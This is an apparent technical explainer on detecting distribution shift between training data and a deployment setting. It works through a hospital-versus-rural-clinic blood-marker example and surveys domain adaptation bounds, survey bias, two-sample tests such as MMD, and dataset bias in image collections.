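In the blood-marker example, the hospital's model gives a 40% risk of illness to patients with a raised marker and 2% to everyone else. Of 1,000 patients at the rural clinic, 200 have a raised marker, so the model predicts 96 ill patients, 80 with a raised marker and 16 without. The clinic actually has 36, 20 with a raised marker and 16 without. The inputs have the same distribution in both places, so a developer who compared them would find no difference by any measure.

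More unlabelled records, which hold inputs but no outcomes, would not help. A second clinic could have the same distribution of inputs as the first, but with 40% of its raised-marker patients ill, as in the city. Any procedure that uses only unlabelled records and the hospital's own data has the same probability of approving the hospital's data for either clinic. If it approves them 95% of the time for the second clinic, it also approves them 95% of the time for the first, where they are misleading. A developer therefore cannot detect a relationship shift from unlabelled data without an assumption about how the hospital and the clinic are related.

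### Assumptions that take the place of labels

Redko, Morvant and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory*, review the assumptions that researchers commonly make when they have labels from one place (the source) and want a model for another (the target). Four of them look like this in the hospital example:

| Assumption | What it would allow | Is it true here? |
|---|---|---|
| The same input carries the same risk in both places (input shift only) | Weighting the hospital's records to match the clinic's inputs | No: 40% against 10% |
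| Ill patients have the same mix of inputs in both places, and so do healthy ones (label shift) | Working out how many clinic patients are ill from how many have a raised marker | No: 83% of ill patients have a raised marker in the city, 56% at the clinic |
| Some single model does well in both places (low joint error) | Expecting a good hospital model to do tolerably at the clinic if the inputs are similar | Partly: the rule "nobody is ill" is wrong for 9.6% of city patients and 3.6% of clinic patients |
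| Every kind of clinic patient is common enough at the hospital (bounded weight ratio) | Learning about all the clinic's patients from hospital records, if the same input also carries the same risk | Yes |

Unlabelled data can confirm only the assumption about the weight ratio. The assumptions of input shift and label shift are both false here, but both give the figure of 96 again, so two methods with different assumptions can agree and both be wrong. Under input shift, the developer has nothing to reweight and keeps the hospital's risks. Under label shift, the developer knows that 83% of ill and 13% of healthy city patients have a raised marker, and calculates that 9.6% of patients would have to be ill for 20% of all patients to have one.

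The same problem affects attempts to estimate a model's accuracy without labels. Suppose the clinic classifies patients as ill if their marker is raised and healthy otherwise. In the city, this rule is right for 864 of 1,000 patients (80 ill patients with a raised marker and 784 healthy patients without one), but at the clinic it is right for only 804. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Saurabh Garg and colleagues, 2022) proposes a method that chooses a confidence threshold so that the share of labelled source cases above it equals the model's accuracy on the source data. The method then estimates the model's accuracy on the target data as the share of unlabelled target cases above the same threshold. Because the clinic's inputs match the city's, this method would give the clinic the city's accuracy. The paper also proves that, in general, finding a model's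 accuracy in a new place is as hard as finding the best model for that place, so every such method depends on an assumption about the shift.

### A bound that includes what nobody has measured

In 2010 Shai Ben-David and colleagues published a limit on how badly a model can do in a new place. Leaving out a correction for sample size, it is

*R*ₜ(*h*) ≤ *R*ₛ(*h*) + *D* + *λ*.

*R*ₜ(*h*) is the share of target cases that the model *h* gets wrong, and *R*ₛ(*h*) is the same share for the source, which the developer can estimate from ordinary test data. *D* measures how much the source and target inputs differ for the class of models under consideration. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of models in the class, between how often the two models disagree on the source and how often they disagree on the target (half of what the literature calls the HΔH-divergence). Computing *D* requires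 no labels. The joint error *λ* is the lowest sum of source error and target error that any one model in the class achieves.

The proof takes three steps. Let *h*\* be the model with the lowest joint error.

1. At the target, *h* is wrong at most as often as *h*\* is wrong plus how often the two disagree.
2. They disagree at the target at most *D* more often than at the source.
3. At the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

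Adding these up gives the bound.

For the rule that treats everyone with a raised marker as ill, the source error is 13.6% and *D* is zero. The best joint model is "nobody is ill", which has an error of 9.6% in the city and 3.6% at the clinic, so *λ* is 13.2% and the bound is 26.8%. The rule's true error at the clinic is 19.6%, so the bound holds. But the 3.6% is the share of clinic patients who are ill, and the developer can't learn it without diagnoses from the clinic. *λ* also doesn't measure relationship shift. If the clinic were exactly like the city, *λ* would rise to 19.2%, because more clinic patients would be ill and no model that uses only this marker could distinguish all of them from healthy patients.

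Redko and colleagues describe two theorems showing that a better learning method cannot remove the need for both similar inputs and a low joint error, even if the same input carries the same risk in both places. If only one of these two conditions is guaranteed, then for any learning method, and any number of labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, there are situations where the method has at least a 50% chance of being wrong about half or more of the target cases.

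One of their examples can be restated in terms of blood tests. Suppose the marker is now a number, and the hospital's machine reports only odd tenths (0.1, 0.3 and so on) while the clinic's reports only even tenths. Everyone in the hospital's records is healthy and everyone at the clinic is ill. No reading occurs in both places, so nothing contradicts the assumption that equal readings carry equal risks. The models call a patient ill if the reading is below some cut-off, and any cut-off has nearly the same share of readings below it in both places. Each place has a cut-off that makes no mistakes there, but the best cut-off for the hospital is wrong about nearly every patient at the clinic.

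Instead of a single prediction, a model can give a prediction set, a range of outcomes that should contain the true one with, say, 90% probability. *Doubly Robust Calibration of Prediction Sets under Covariate Shift* (Yang, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2022) assumes that only the inputs shift, which is the most convenient assumption about labels. It proves that any method that guarantees the 90% with a limited sample will usually give infinitely wide ranges, unless the developer already knows either exactly how the inputs shift or how the outcome depends on them. The paper's own method gives an approximation instead of a guarantee, and it approaches 90% as the sample grows if it estimates at least one of the two well.

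### How many examples the assumptions save

Ben-David and Ruth Urner asked in 2012 how much data a developer needs when very generous assumptions hold. As Redko and colleagues present the result, the same input always has the same label at the source and the target, and every kind of target case is at least half as common at the source. Only two models are possible, "everyone is ill" and "everyone is healthy", and one of them is exactly right at the target. A single diagnosis from the target would show which one.

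Without that diagnosis, any method needs at least

√((1 − 2(*ε* + *δ*)) × |**X**|)

examples from the two places combined, where |**X**| is the number of distinct inputs that can occur, *ε* is the error the developer will tolerate and *δ* is the chance of exceeding it. For patients described by 30 yes-or-no answers, there are about a billion distinct inputs. With *ε* and *δ* both at 0.1, the minimum is about 25,000 examples. With 60 answers it is over 800 million.

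The square root comes from the same arithmetic as the birthday problem, in which 23 people are enough for an even chance of a shared birthday. In the hard case, the target's patients occupy half of the possible inputs and all have one label, while the source covers both halves and has both labels. The method can identify the label of the target's half only from a target patient whose answers exactly match those of a labelled source patient, and such matches are rare until the samples are large.

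This result makes it harder to argue that a large unlabelled sample can replace a small labelled one, but unlabelled data can still help. Ben-David and Urner also gave a method that divides the space of inputs into small boxes, discards source cases from boxes with no target cases, and trains on the rest. The method works with enough data if identical inputs have the same label, the source covers the target well, and labels do not change abruptly between neighbouring inputs. However, the number of unlabelled target cases required by their guarantee grows very quickly with the number of features.

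### Testing whether to accept a model

Because *D* compares every pair of models in a class, known methods for computing it can take exponential time even for simple classes. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2024), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, avoid this by letting the learning procedure refuse. It receives labelled source cases and unlabelled target cases, runs a test, and either rejects or accepts and supplies a model. It must meet two conditions:

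- Soundness: with high probability, if the procedure accepts, the model's error at the target is at most *ε*.
- Completeness: if the inputs have exactly the same distribution in both places, the procedure accepts with high probability.

If a dataset's inputs differ somewhat from the target's, the procedure can reject it even though it would have worked. But the developer doesn't have to assume anything about the target's inputs.

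One version of the test compares moments, which are averages of single features and of products of several features. It rejects if a moment of the target's inputs is too far from the source's. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the source data, which works for kinds of model that polynomials approximate closely enough. Another version first uses the source labels to narrow down the plausible models, then checks that few target cases fall where those models disagree. This second check is sensible for any dataset because it looks for differences only where they could change a prediction.

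The guarantee on error, however, depends on how inputs relate to labels. In its basic form, it assumes that a single rule produces every label in both places. Klivans and colleagues also treat the case where no rule in the class is perfect. The guaranteed error is then a multiple of *λ*, plus *ε*, and they proved that no such procedure can avoid the dependence on *λ*. At the rural clinic the inputs match, so by completeness the procedure must accept, and its guarantee again includes the unmeasured *λ*.

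The efficient procedures also need source inputs that follow a known and convenient distribution, such as the normal distribution, which hospital records rarely do. For some kinds of model, any procedure that meets the two conditions takes time exponential in the number of features. A follow-up paper, *Learning Intersections of Halfspaces with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2024), showed that a broad family of fast algorithms fails even for a single straight dividing line between two classes, unless both classes are reasonably common in the source data. Medical data often break that condition, because most patients do not have the illness.

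### What labels from the clinic can settle

A few hundred diagnoses can refute the assumption that the hospital's figure of 40% holds at the clinic, although no number of unlabelled records could cast doubt on it. Suppose the clinic follows up 300 randomly chosen patients and records who is ill. About 60 will have a raised marker, and about six of those will be ill, which gives a 95% confidence interval for the risk of roughly 5% to 20%. If the risk were 40%, the chance of seeing six or fewer ill patients out of 60 would be less than one in a million.

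The clinic knows everyone's marker before the follow-up, so for the same effort it can choose 150 patients at random from those with a raised marker and 150 from the rest. The interval for patients with a raised marker then narrows to about 6% to 16%. To estimate the illness rate among all patients, the clinic can restore the true proportions with weights, as in the apple example.

| Clinic patients followed up | With a raised marker | Of these, ill | 95% interval for the risk |
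|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 60 | 6 | 5% to 20% |
| 300, half of them chosen for a raised marker | 150 | 15 | 6% to 16% |
| A subgroup that makes up 5% of the random 300 | 3 | 0 | 0% to 56% |

The table's last row is for a minority that makes up a twentieth of the clinic's patients. The random sample has about 15 of them, three with a raised marker, and most likely none of the three is ill. The interval is then 0% to 56%, which includes both the clinic's 10% and the hospital's 40%. If one of the three were ill, the interval would be about 6% to 79%, which still includes both. For an interval as narrow as the one for all patients, the clinic needs 60 members of the minority with a raised marker. It has to diagnose only those 60, but must search the records of about 6,000 patients to find them.

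With enough labelled cases from the target, source data may also stop helping. Redko and colleagues give an error bound for a model trained on a weighted mix of source and target labels. The bound depends on *A*, the total gap between the places, including the joint error, and *V*, the flexibility of the class of models (its VC dimension, the largest number of cases that it can label in every possible way). Once the developer has more than about *V*/*A*² labelled target cases, the bound is lowest when training ignores the source. A linear model with ten features has a *V* of 11, so with a gap of 0.1, the threshold is about 1,100 cases. Minimizing the bound may not minimize the actual error, and the developer doesn't know *A* exactly. But the result suggests that adding old hospital records to a good local dataset can make a model worse.

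### Why a bigger dataset can still be wrong

All these intervals assume that the clinic chose its patients at random. Developers often have something larger but less orderly, such as every record that a data company could obtain. In *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (2018), the statistician Xiao-Li Meng wrote the error of an average from such data as a product of three factors:

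average in the data − average in the population = *ρ* × √((1 − *f*)/*f*) × *σ*.

Here *ρ* is the correlation, across the whole population, between being in the data and having the outcome, *f* is the share of the population in the data, and *σ* is the standard deviation of the outcome. The formula is an identity, so it holds exactly for any dataset, however it was collected.

Suppose the clinic belongs to a rural district with 100,000 patients, of whom 3,600 are ill. A company has records for 10,000 of the district's patients. Ill people see doctors more often, so the company has records for about 18% of the ill patients and 10% of the healthy ones. Its data include 640 ill people, a rate of 6.4% instead of 3.6%. In the identity, *ρ* is only 0.05, the middle factor is 3 and *σ* is 0.186, which multiply to give the error of 2.8 percentage points. A random sample of 44 patients would typically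 be about as far off.

If the company expands to a region ten times the size with the same habits, it will have 100,000 records and the same error. It will be more certain of the wrong answer, because its confidence interval will shrink to about 0.15 percentage points either side of 6.4%.

Valerie Bradley and colleagues, including Meng, applied the identity to American surveys in *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimated US Vaccine Uptake* (2021). A survey run through Facebook had about 250,000 responses a week, and one run by the Census Bureau had about 75,000 every two weeks. In May 2021, the Facebook survey overestimated the share of adults with at least one dose of a Covid-19 vaccine by 17 percentage points compared with official counts, and the Census Bureau survey overestimated it by 14. A panel survey by Axios and Ipsos had about 1,000 responses a week but more careful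 recruitment and weighting, and its estimate was much closer. Bradley and colleagues calculated that a survey of 250,000 people could be as inaccurate as a random sample of 10.

The large surveys had also weighted their responses. Weights can remove the part of *ρ* that comes from recorded characteristics, such as age, but not the part that arises if vaccinated people answer surveys more often than unvaccinated people of the same age. The researchers could measure the remaining error only because official counts provided the true answer. A developer usually has no such count, because a model would rarely be needed if someone had already diagnosed every patient.

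The identity holds for any quantity that has a value for each person, including whether a finished model is wrong about them. A hospital that tests a model on all patients with complete records could therefore misjudge its accuracy if those patients are easier to diagnose than others.

### Random sampling from the target population

With random selection, *ρ* is zero on average over repeated samples, and its typical size in any one sample is about one divided by the square root of the population size. In the district of 100,000 patients, that is 0.003 instead of 0.05. This result requires no assumptions about how illness depends on the marker, which is why the strongest positive results start from a list of the target population and a known chance of selection for everyone on it.

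The simplest case is a model that already exists, such as the hospital's. The clinic runs it on all 1,000 patients and gets a total of 96 predicted illnesses. Among the 300 randomly chosen patients whom the clinic has diagnosed, the model predicts about 29 illnesses and the clinic finds about 11. The model overpredicts by six per 100 patients, or 60 per 1,000, so the clinic subtracts 60 from 96 and gets 36. Over repeated samples, this corrected total is unbiased however bad the model is, and a better model only makes it more precise.

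If the clinic also trains the model on its sample, the model will look better on its training cases than on other people. *On design-unbiased algorithmic Machine Learning* addresses this by repeatedly splitting the sample at random into training and test cases. The method requires that the model's expected prediction for a person be the same whether that person is a test case or outside the sample entirely. Simple random sampling followed by a simple random split meets this condition. The clinic can then use the errors on the test cases to estimate the errors for everyone it did not follow up, and subtracting the average test error removes the bias from the predicted total.

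The paper tests this on 10,000 satellite images, some of which show coffee fields. The researchers treated the images as the whole population and drew 100 separate samples of 200. A method that predicts each image's label from the five most similar sampled images, compared on five features, underestimated the share of coffee fields by 1.7 percentage points on average. The correction reduced this error to 0.1 points. The estimates of accuracy were also very close to the true values, at 92.3% against 92.2% for the corrected method. But the uncorrected method classified more images correctly, 94.4%, because the correction pushed some predicted probabilities below zero or above one. A developer may therefore have to choose between an unbiased total and the best prediction for each case.

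The guarantee applies only to totals and average accuracy, so an individual patient can still get a poor prediction. It covers the patients on the list at the time, not those who arrive next year. The proof for accuracy requires a classifier that randomises, for instance by labelling a patient with a 40% risk as ill four times in ten, which few clinics would accept. The chance of selection is known only if the people selected provide an outcome. If a third of the 300 patients don't return for a diagnosis because they feel well, *ρ* is no longer close to zero.

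### Recent methods and the labels they need

Some recent work tries to measure input shift and relationship shift together. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* uses its pairing of nearby inputs to derive a bound without *λ*:

target error ≤ source error + *a* × input shift + *b* × relationship shift.

The factors *a* and *b* depend on how sharply the model's output can change between neighbouring inputs and how sharply the penalty for a mistake can change. The DataShifts algorithm estimates both shifts, and it needs labelled samples from both the source and the target. When data have many features, two samples can appear far apart even if both come from the source or both from the target. DataShifts corrects for this by splitting each sample in half, measuring the distance between the halves, and using the result to adjust the distance between source and target.

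In the hospital example, the bound is exact. The input shift is zero, and the relationship shift is 0.2 × (0.40 − 0.10) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. Adding these to the source error of 13.6% gives 19.6%, the clinic's true error.

Estimating that 6% is harder, because the data show only whether each patient is ill, not the patient's risk. The algorithm pairs patients from the two places and checks whether their labels differ. With large samples, patients with the same marker would have different labels in about 11.5% of pairs, nearly double the true shift. Two separate samples from the hospital itself would give 12.7%, though there is no shift between them. The paper proves a limit on this upward bias and argues that the bias is small when inputs determine labels fairly well. That is reasonable for photographs of everyday objects but not for a marker that leaves a patient with a 40% risk.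 A developer can compare the illness rates in the two places when there is a single marker, but with hundreds of features there may be no two patients alike to compare.

The researchers tested the algorithm on data from a contest to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes change state. They trained a model on 60 families of enzymes and applied it to 120 others. The estimated bounds were mostly a little above the actual errors. Relationship shift accounted for a large part of the bounds, which helps explain why thousands of contestants had struggled. An earlier version of the work, *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, reports that the bounds also followed the errors when the model was trained on a single family. On a collection of images in different styles, such as photographs and drawings, the bounds were much too high, although they still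 rose and fell with the error. For tasks like that, the algorithm may be more useful for ranking places than for predicting how well a model will do in them.

Another approach still requires target labels but is designed to need fewer of them. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (Shanmugam, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2025) presents SSME, a method that analyses the scores several models give to the same cases. SSME assumes that each label has its own distribution of scores across the models. It uses the labelled cases to match distributions to labels and the unlabelled cases to estimate the distributions' shapes. It then estimates how likely each label is for every unlabelled case, and computes each model's accuracy from those probabilities.

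SSME's estimates had about a fifth of the error of estimates from the labelled cases alone in tests with 20, 50 or 100 labelled cases and 1,000 unlabelled ones. The tasks included hospital records and online comments. This could be a large saving for a small clinic that can afford only 50 diagnoses. But the method assumes that the labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution, as they did in those tests. The rural clinic could not use the hospital's diagnoses as its labelled cases, because SSME would then associate scores typical of a raised marker with a 40% risk. The clinic's own diagnoses could also distort the estimates if its doctors had tested only the patients who already seemed ill.

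## Comparing a dataset with a sample from the place of use

Records without outcomes are easy to collect and can show that a dataset lacks some of the patients, streets or flying conditions that a model will encounter, but they cannot reveal a relationship shift. They therefore help test the second of the five claims, that the dataset's inputs match or cover those in the deployment context. The test requires a reference sample, which is data taken to stand for the target population, or at least some published figures about that population.

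### Group shares and single variables

The simplest comparison requires only a table of group shares from a census or a register. Suppose the rural clinic's register lists 40% of patients as under 40, 35% as aged 40 to 64 and 25% as 65 or older. A chi-squared goodness-of-fit test checks whether the hospital's records could be a random sample from a population with these shares:

χ² = Σ (*Oᵢ* − *n pᵢ*)² / (*n pᵢ*)

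Here *n* is the number of records, *Oᵢ* is how many of them fall in group *i*, and *pᵢ* is that group's share in the register. With three groups, the value for a random sample exceeds 5.99 only 5% of the time, so a dataset fails if its value is above 5.99. The test is reliable only if the expected count *n pᵢ* is about five or more in every group. The table shows three possible datasets.

| Records | Under 40 | 40 to 64 | 65 or older | χ² | Result | *V* |
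|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 19 | 16 | 5 | 3.3 | Pass | 0.29 |
| 1,000 | 430 | 350 | 220 | 5.9 | Pass | 0.08 |
| 10,000 | 4,300 | 3,500 | 2,200 | 58.5 | Fail | 0.08 |

The dataset of 40 records passes even though older patients are half as common in it as at the clinic, because chance could easily produce such a gap in so few records. The datasets of 1,000 and 10,000 records have identical shares, but only the larger one fails. A dataset may therefore pass because it is small, or fail because of a difference too slight to affect any patient.

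The last column gives Cramér's *V*, which is √(χ²/*n*) for this kind of comparison. It measures the size of the difference, so it is the same for the two larger datasets. It is not much use for very small datasets, since even a random sample of 40 would typically have a *V* of about 0.2.

A developer who wants to show that two populations are similar should first say how much difference is acceptable. Suppose 20% of the hospital's patients have a raised marker, and the developer accepts a difference of two percentage points. If 60 of 300 randomly chosen clinic patients have a raised marker, the 95% interval runs from about 15.5% to 24.5%, which is too wide to show that the clinic's share is within two points of the hospital's. Even if a larger sample also came out at exactly 20%, it would need about 1,540 patients to narrow the interval to two points either side.

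Another weakness of census figures is that they describe residents, not patients. If older people visit the clinic more often, a dataset that matches the local census will contain too few of them. Registers and censuses also record only a few characteristics. They are unlikely to include how long people wait before seeing a doctor, so a test that relies on them probably can't compare the dataset with local patients on that variable.

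### Flight data and a declared operating range

Engineers can sometimes specify in advance what their data should look like. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* describes this approach for two experimental neural networks that advise an aircraft how to avoid another aircraft. One network gives vertical advice and the other gives horizontal advice. Each had a dataset of 1.97 million rows from simulated flights. For every input, the researchers specified an operating range, such as a relative altitude of up to 2,800 feet above or below, and a target distribution within that range. They then divided most of the ranges into 100 bins each and compared the data with the target distribution.

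The target distribution for one input, the time left until the two aircraft are closest, follows from simple physics. If neither aircraft accelerates, this time falls by one second every second, so recordings made at a fixed rate should be spread evenly over its range. Few social applications have anything similar, because no law of physics predicts who will apply for a job or visit a clinic.

The times matched their even target almost perfectly, but they failed the chi-squared test at every number of bins the researchers tried, because with so many rows even a negligible deviation counts as significant. The researchers therefore replaced the test with two measures of size, *V* and the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

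*D* = Σ *pᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/*qᵢ*),

where *pᵢ* is the target share of bin *i* and *qᵢ* is its share of the data. *D* is zero for a perfect match and grows quickly when the data leave a bin nearly empty that should be well filled. For a completely empty bin it would be infinite, so the researchers substituted a share of one in a million.

| Input | Target | Bins with any data | *D* | *V* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
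| Time to closest approach (vertical system) | Even | 100% | 0.0002 | 0.001 |
| Relative altitude | Normal | 90% | 1.04 | 0.17 |
| Own vertical speed | Normal | 64% | 1.55 | 0.24 |
| Bearing of the other aircraft | Even | 99% | 1.12 | 0.28 |
| Relative heading | Even | 95% | 1.16 | 0.56 |

An input passes only if it has data in every bin and both measures are within a tolerance. The last four inputs in the table fail because they have empty bins. Their values of *D* are also far above 0.5, the threshold for failure on the study's scale, although a *V* of 0.17 counts as good on that scale. The researchers attribute this disagreement to empty bins, which affect *D* much more than *V*.

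Part of the explanation may be that the published values of *V* are too low, perhaps because the calculation also divided by the number of bins. By the study's formula, a *V* of 0.17 means that the share of the data in any band of altitudes differs from its target by at most about 8 percentage points. This is hard to reconcile with the study's description of the data as largely within 500 feet of zero, because the target is spread broadly across the whole range.

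A failed test can mean that the target distribution is wrong, so the poor result for altitude doesn't show that the data are unlike real flights. The researchers chose a normal distribution as the target from expert judgement, and they concede that it was probably too broad, since real encounters tend to happen at small differences in altitude. They recommend replacing such assumptions with surveillance records of real flights. The comparison also ignored data outside the declared range, although the recorded times covered nearly four times that range. Ignoring those data is reasonable if the system will never operate outside the range, but no test of the data can establish that it won't.

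### Coverage checks and metric libraries

A coverage check needs only a list of the relevant kinds of case and a minimum number of examples for each. A failure is easy to act on because it shows which kinds need more examples. A pass means only that the dataset meets the minimum for every kind on the list, and the collision-avoidance study's minimum of one example per kind is very low. The researchers suggest instead calculating how many examples of each kind are needed for a reliable estimate.

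Combinations of variables are harder to cover. Ten variables with ten bins each have ten billion combinations, so nobody can fill them all. Checking every pair of variables is more practical because there are only 45 pairs and 4,500 cells, but a dataset could pass and still have no poor, elderly women. Another option is to draw the smallest shape that encloses all the examples and check whether new cases fall inside it, but this can miss gaps in the middle. For example, data from a hospital that treated only newborns and people over 80 would appear to cover 40-year-olds. For the blood-marker model, it may be more useful to find the most similar hospital record for each clinic patient and have a doctor look at the patients with no close match.

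Developers can also choose metrics from a ready-made collection such as *Metric Hub* (Becker, Oppelt and colleagues, 2026), which has 60 metrics for medical data and a card explaining the uses and pitfalls of each. Developers can narrow the choice by answering questions in decision trees, such as whether a correct reference measurement exists. The researchers used the trees to select 16 metrics for PTB-XL, a public collection of 21,837 heart recordings.

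One of these was the Hill number, which here is 1/Σ*sᵢ*², where *sᵢ* is the share of group *i*. It can be read as the effective number of equally large groups. For sex, it was 2.00 in the full collection and 1.47 in the researchers' subset of 4,000 men and 1,000 women. The range of the patients' ages, 298 years, needed more interpretation, because the dataset's creators had recorded the oldest patients as 300 to protect their privacy. For errors in the diagnoses, the decision tree led to no usable metric, since many recordings had only one annotator.

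Becker and colleagues set no thresholds for their metrics and doubt that fixed ones could work for every use, so the metrics are better for comparing versions of a dataset than for approving one. Their experiment also shows why checking one variable at a time can mislead. When they kept only the recordings from one device, the average age rose from 63 to 71 and the mix of diagnoses changed too. A developer who noticed only the difference in devices might blame the equipment for errors that arose because the patients were older or sicker.

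### Testing many variables at once

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records instead of single variables. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, define it as the largest difference between two populations in the average of any function from a certain class:

MMD(*P*, *Q*) = max over *f* with ‖*f*‖ ≤ 1 of [average of *f* over *P* − average of *f* over *Q*].

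(Strictly, it is a supremum, since there may be no single best function.) The condition ‖*f*‖ ≤ 1 limits how large and how jagged *f* can be. Nobody has to search through these functions, because the answer depends only on a kernel *k*, a score for how similar two records are. For *n* hospital records *x* and *m* clinic records *y*, *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests* (2026) gives the usual unbiased estimate:

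MMD² ≈ [1/(*n*(*n*−1))] Σ*ᵢ*≠*ᵢ′* *k*(*xᵢ*, *xᵢ′*) + [1/(*m*(*m*−1))] Σ*ⱼ*≠*ⱼ′* *k*(*yⱼ*, *yⱼ′*) − [2/(*nm*)] Σ*ᵢ* Σ*ⱼ* *k*(*xᵢ*, *yⱼ*).

MMD² is the average similarity of two hospital records, plus that of two clinic records, minus twice that of a hospital record and a clinic record. If both places have the same distribution, the terms cancel on average. For example, a kernel can be 1 when two patients have the same marker result and 0 otherwise. If 20% of patients at both places have a raised marker, any two patients match 68% of the time, so MMD² is 0.68 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.68 = 0. If the clinic's share were 50%, MMD² would be 0.68 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0.18.

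A developer can test whether the measured difference between the dataset and the local sample is too large to be chance. The developer pools the records, splits them at random into two groups of the original sizes and recalculates the difference, repeating this many times. The dataset fails if the real difference is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones. The test requires individual records from both places, because published totals do not show how variables combine.

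The result depends on the kernel. A common choice for numerical data is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−*d*²/2*σ*²), where *d* is the distance between two records. *Finite-Sample Unbiased Variance of MMD under Unbalanced Sampling* (2026) describes the usual rule of setting *σ* to the median distance between all pairs. With some other kernels, MMD can be zero for two different distributions, as *Maximum Mean Discrepancy with Unequal Sample Sizes via Generalized U-Statistics* (2025) notes. For instance, if the kernel multiplies two patients' ages, the test compares only average ages, so a clinic where everyone is 40 would match one where half the patients are 20 and half are 60. Even with a good kernel, such tests become worse at detecting differences as the number of variables grows, according to *On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (2014). Passing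 the test on records with hundreds of fields is therefore weak evidence of a match. If the test does find a difference, it does not identify the fields responsible.

The classifier two-sample test, the subject of *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016), takes a different approach:

1. Label every hospital record 0 and every clinic record 1, using equal numbers of each.
2. Train a classifier on half of the records to predict this label.
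3. Measure its accuracy on the other half.
4. Compare the accuracy with the 50% expected from guessing.

The classifier needs an accuracy of about 58% on 100 records in the second half, or 50.8% on 10,000, before the developer can rule out chance at the 5% level. The accuracy also roughly indicates the size of the difference. If 20% of hospital patients and 50% of clinic patients had a raised marker, the best classifier that uses only the marker would be right 65% of the time. If the classifier does no better than chance, the two places may match, or the classifier may have been too simple or had too few examples to find a difference.

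*Two-Sample Test Based on Classification Probability* (2019) points out that the classifier's probabilities also show how much more common a kind of record is in one place than in the other. If the classifier correctly gives a record an 80% chance of coming from the clinic, such records are four times as common there. A developer willing to assume that only the distribution of inputs differs between the two places can use these ratios as weights.

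When a test finds a difference between the datasets, the developer still has to find out what it is and whether it matters. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) compares methods for detecting a shift. The best was to summarise each input with an already trained classifier and then apply a two-sample test. Classifiers trained to separate the two datasets were more helpful for describing a shift and judging whether it was harmful. For instance, the clinic could first diagnose the patients who look least like the hospital's and check the model on them. *What is different between these datasets?* (Babbar, Guo and Rudin, 2024) offers tools for explaining differences to people. One shows typical examples that are rarer in one dataset than in the other. Another finds the records a developer would have to remove to make the same features equally important in both.

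### Telling image collections apart

Computer vision researchers were using classifiers to compare datasets well before most of this work. In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of 12 popular collections and trained a simple classifier to identify which collection an image came from, a task they called "Name That Dataset". The classifier was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% for guessing. When they used only cropped pictures of cars from five collections, accuracy was 61%, compared with 20% for guessing. One collection had mostly side views of cars, and another had many racing cars.

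Newer models can still identify which dataset an image came from, even when the datasets are larger and more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) trained a network on a million images from each of three collections: YFCC, from the photo-sharing site Flickr; CC, from the wider web; and DataComp, from the web archive Common Crawl. The network identified the source of new images with 84.7% accuracy, where guessing would give 33.3%. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse labelled examples for as long as they liked, averaged 45.4%. As a control, Liu and He divided YFCC at random into three sets. The network could memorise which set a training image belonged to, but it did no better than chance on new images, so its success on the original collections came from differences between them.

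Liu and He also tried to rule out trivial differences such as file compression. They added noise, changed colours and blurred the images, and accuracy stayed at 75% or higher. It was still 68.4% when they shrank every image to 32 by 32 pixels. They concluded that the network was using more than low-level traces, but did not establish what else it used.

In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the same three collections and trained a new classifier each time.

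| What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original images | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Map of what each pixel shows, such as sky or wall | 69.8% |
| Long written description | 66.1% |
| One-sentence description | 63.8% |
| List of the objects present | about 52% |
| Average colour only | 48.5% |

An AI model generated the descriptions from the images, and the classifier received only the text. YFCC had more outdoor scenes and groups of people, while DataComp had more products and graphics on plain backgrounds. Zeng and colleagues attribute some of these differences to how the collections were made. YFCC's images come from Flickr, where users upload their own photographs, while DataComp's creators kept images that resembled ImageNet, an older collection in which most pictures show a single object.

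### Resolution or content?

Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the high accuracies mostly reflect image resolution. Researchers resize all images to the same dimensions before training, but resizing leaves different traces in small images than in large ones, and the typical image size differs between the three collections.

Saleknia and Sabokrou trained three networks to tell the collections apart, with accuracies of 84% to 87%, and then tested them on computer-generated textures with no recognisable content. At 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, the networks assigned 75% to 83% of the textures to DataComp. At 640 by 640, a common size in CC, they assigned 49% to 57% to CC. When the researchers reduced all images to 112 by 112 pixels and enlarged them again before training, accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%. When they trained networks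 on only the difference between each image and a shrunk and re-enlarged copy, accuracy reached about 89%.

The texture experiment is the most convincing of the three, because the textures contain only size and pattern. The other two are less clear, because shrinking an image removes real detail along with traces of its original size, and the difference images still contain the edges of objects. Zeng and colleagues had also shrunk large images to 500 pixels on the shorter side and noticed little effect on accuracy, though this would not remove differences among smaller images.

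To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou used DINOv2, a model that turns images into numerical features and whose training discourages sensitivity to scale. They grouped the images into three clusters by these features, without using the collection labels, and then paired each cluster with a collection in the way that classified the most images correctly. This pairing was right for 46.95% of images. They describe this as near chance and conclude that earlier work greatly overstated the differences in content.

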